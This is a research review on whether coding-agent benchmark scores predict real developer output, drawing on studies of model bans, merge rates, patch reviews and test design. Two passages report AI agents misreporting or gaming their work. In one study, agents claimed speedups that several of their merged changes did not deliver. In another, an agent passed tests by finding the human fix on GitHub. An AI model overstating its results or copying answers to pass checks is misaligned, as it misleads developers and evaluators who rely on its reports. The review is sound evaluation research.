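The most direct comparison of benchmark scores with later work is Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the ban with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

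Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (range −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five upgrades to newer models. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (range −1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, but this could easily be due to chance.

Before Fable 5's release, its future users already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5's lead of 10.8 points equals about 35% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 failed. If Fable 5 also got 35% of the unmerged pull requests merged, the merge rate would rise by only 2.6 points. Hua's estimate for pull requests that used Fable 5 is 2.7 points, with a range from −2.6 to +8.0. This estimate from the ban is therefore consistent with both a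 benefit proportional to the benchmark lead and no benefit at all.

The upgrades are stronger evidence against a proportional benefit, because merging a third of the unmerged pull requests would have raised the merge rate by about 1.7 points. However, the developers chose when to upgrade, and many pull requests may stay unmerged for reasons unrelated to the model. He and colleagues likewise found no extra gain among AI users after three model releases, but few developers at that company still worked without AI, so the comparison was imprecise.

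Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already handle. If so, a model that solves harder benchmark problems would add little until developers gave it harder work. Pull-request descriptions didn't get longer after the upgrades, and the share of new features didn't rise, so there was no sign that developers had started giving agents harder work.

A merge was also weaker evidence of code quality in Hua's data than in METR's review. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and nobody else had approved it in 90%. These merges show only that developers accepted their own work. If a better model's main advantage were code that other people find easier to maintain, the merge rate would not show it.

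Even accepted code may not do what the agent claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents claimed made software faster. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 changes altered how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

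### Scores can be too high or too low

A test overstates an agent's usefulness when it passes code that maintainers would reject or when the agent copies an existing fix. Both problems arose in an earlier study, METR (2025), which gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. In several other runs, which METR excluded, it had found the human solution on GitHub. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none could be merged as they were. Of the four that had passed the developers' tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation.

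But a patch that nobody would merge can still save work. METR estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes on average across all 15 patches. The original developers had spent about 78 minutes per task. For a single task,

time saved = time to do it by hand − (time to write the request + time to review the patch + time to repair it)

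An average passing patch would save time if writing the request and reviewing the patch took less than 52 minutes. Across all 15 patches, the average limit would be 36 minutes. A benchmark that counts only mergeable patches would give the agent zero in both cases. The repair times behind these limits are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. The tasks came from projects in METR's early-2025 trial, where developers were slower with AI, so the other time spent using AI can exceed the time it saves.

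Scores can also be too low because the tests reject correct code, or because the agent lacks information and tools that it would have in a real project. A developer can explain what a vague request means, point out a mistake or supply a missing file. Agents in UserSWE solved far more tasks after several such messages than after one. However, agents in SWE-Interact did worse when the user gave them the requirements gradually.

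These errors can roughly cancel out without making the score informative. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but 8 of those passes depend on finding the fix online. Maintainers accept half of the other 52 patches, which leaves 26. If one round of review then fixes 40% of the remaining 74 tasks, the developer ends up with about 56 acceptable patches. That is close to the score of 60, but the score doesn't show that 74 tasks needed a round of corrections.

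### Whether some test conditions predict usefulness better

No published study appears to have tested whether scores under one set of conditions predict later outcomes better than scores under another. We don't know, for example, whether sealed or open-network tests better predict which agent will be most useful to developers. Hua compared models, not test conditions. Multi-turn tests resemble real sessions more closely than one-shot tests do, but that alone doesn't show they predict results better.

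Jain reports that model rankings on Cursor's internal benchmark match measurements from live use more closely than rankings on public benchmarks do. The internal benchmark has shorter requests, different tasks and a different grading method, so the better match can't be attributed to any one of these. Cursor also sells the agent and chose the live measurements.

Live experiments can reveal effects that no test of the model would show. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report on code suggestions in an editor, notes that benchmarks don't perfectly predict results with users. In one experiment, the model stayed the same, but the editor no longer repeated suggestions that users had ignored. Users then dismissed 22% fewer suggestions.

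A company can make its tests more like its own work without experimenting on users. *REAP* (2026) builds tasks from real sessions, pairing developers' original prompts with automatic tests. It also describes shadow deployment, in which a new agent handles the same requests as the current one but users never see its output. The new agent gets realistic requests, but users can't correct its work, so shadow deployment can't show how a session would have continued.

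To compare test conditions directly, researchers could score several agents under each condition, randomly assign the agents to developers, and see which condition's scores best predict the developers' results. This would take many agents, because with only eight, an observed correlation of 0.8 between scores and results would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.96.

A company with one agent could instead test a single condition, such as web access. It would first measure how much blocking the web lowers the agent's benchmark score, then block the web in randomly chosen work sessions and check whether the share of accepted changes falls by a similar amount. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 sessions in each group, and more if a few developers contributed most of them. Cursor has already done the live-product half of such a test by removing a code-search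 tool to see where it mattered.
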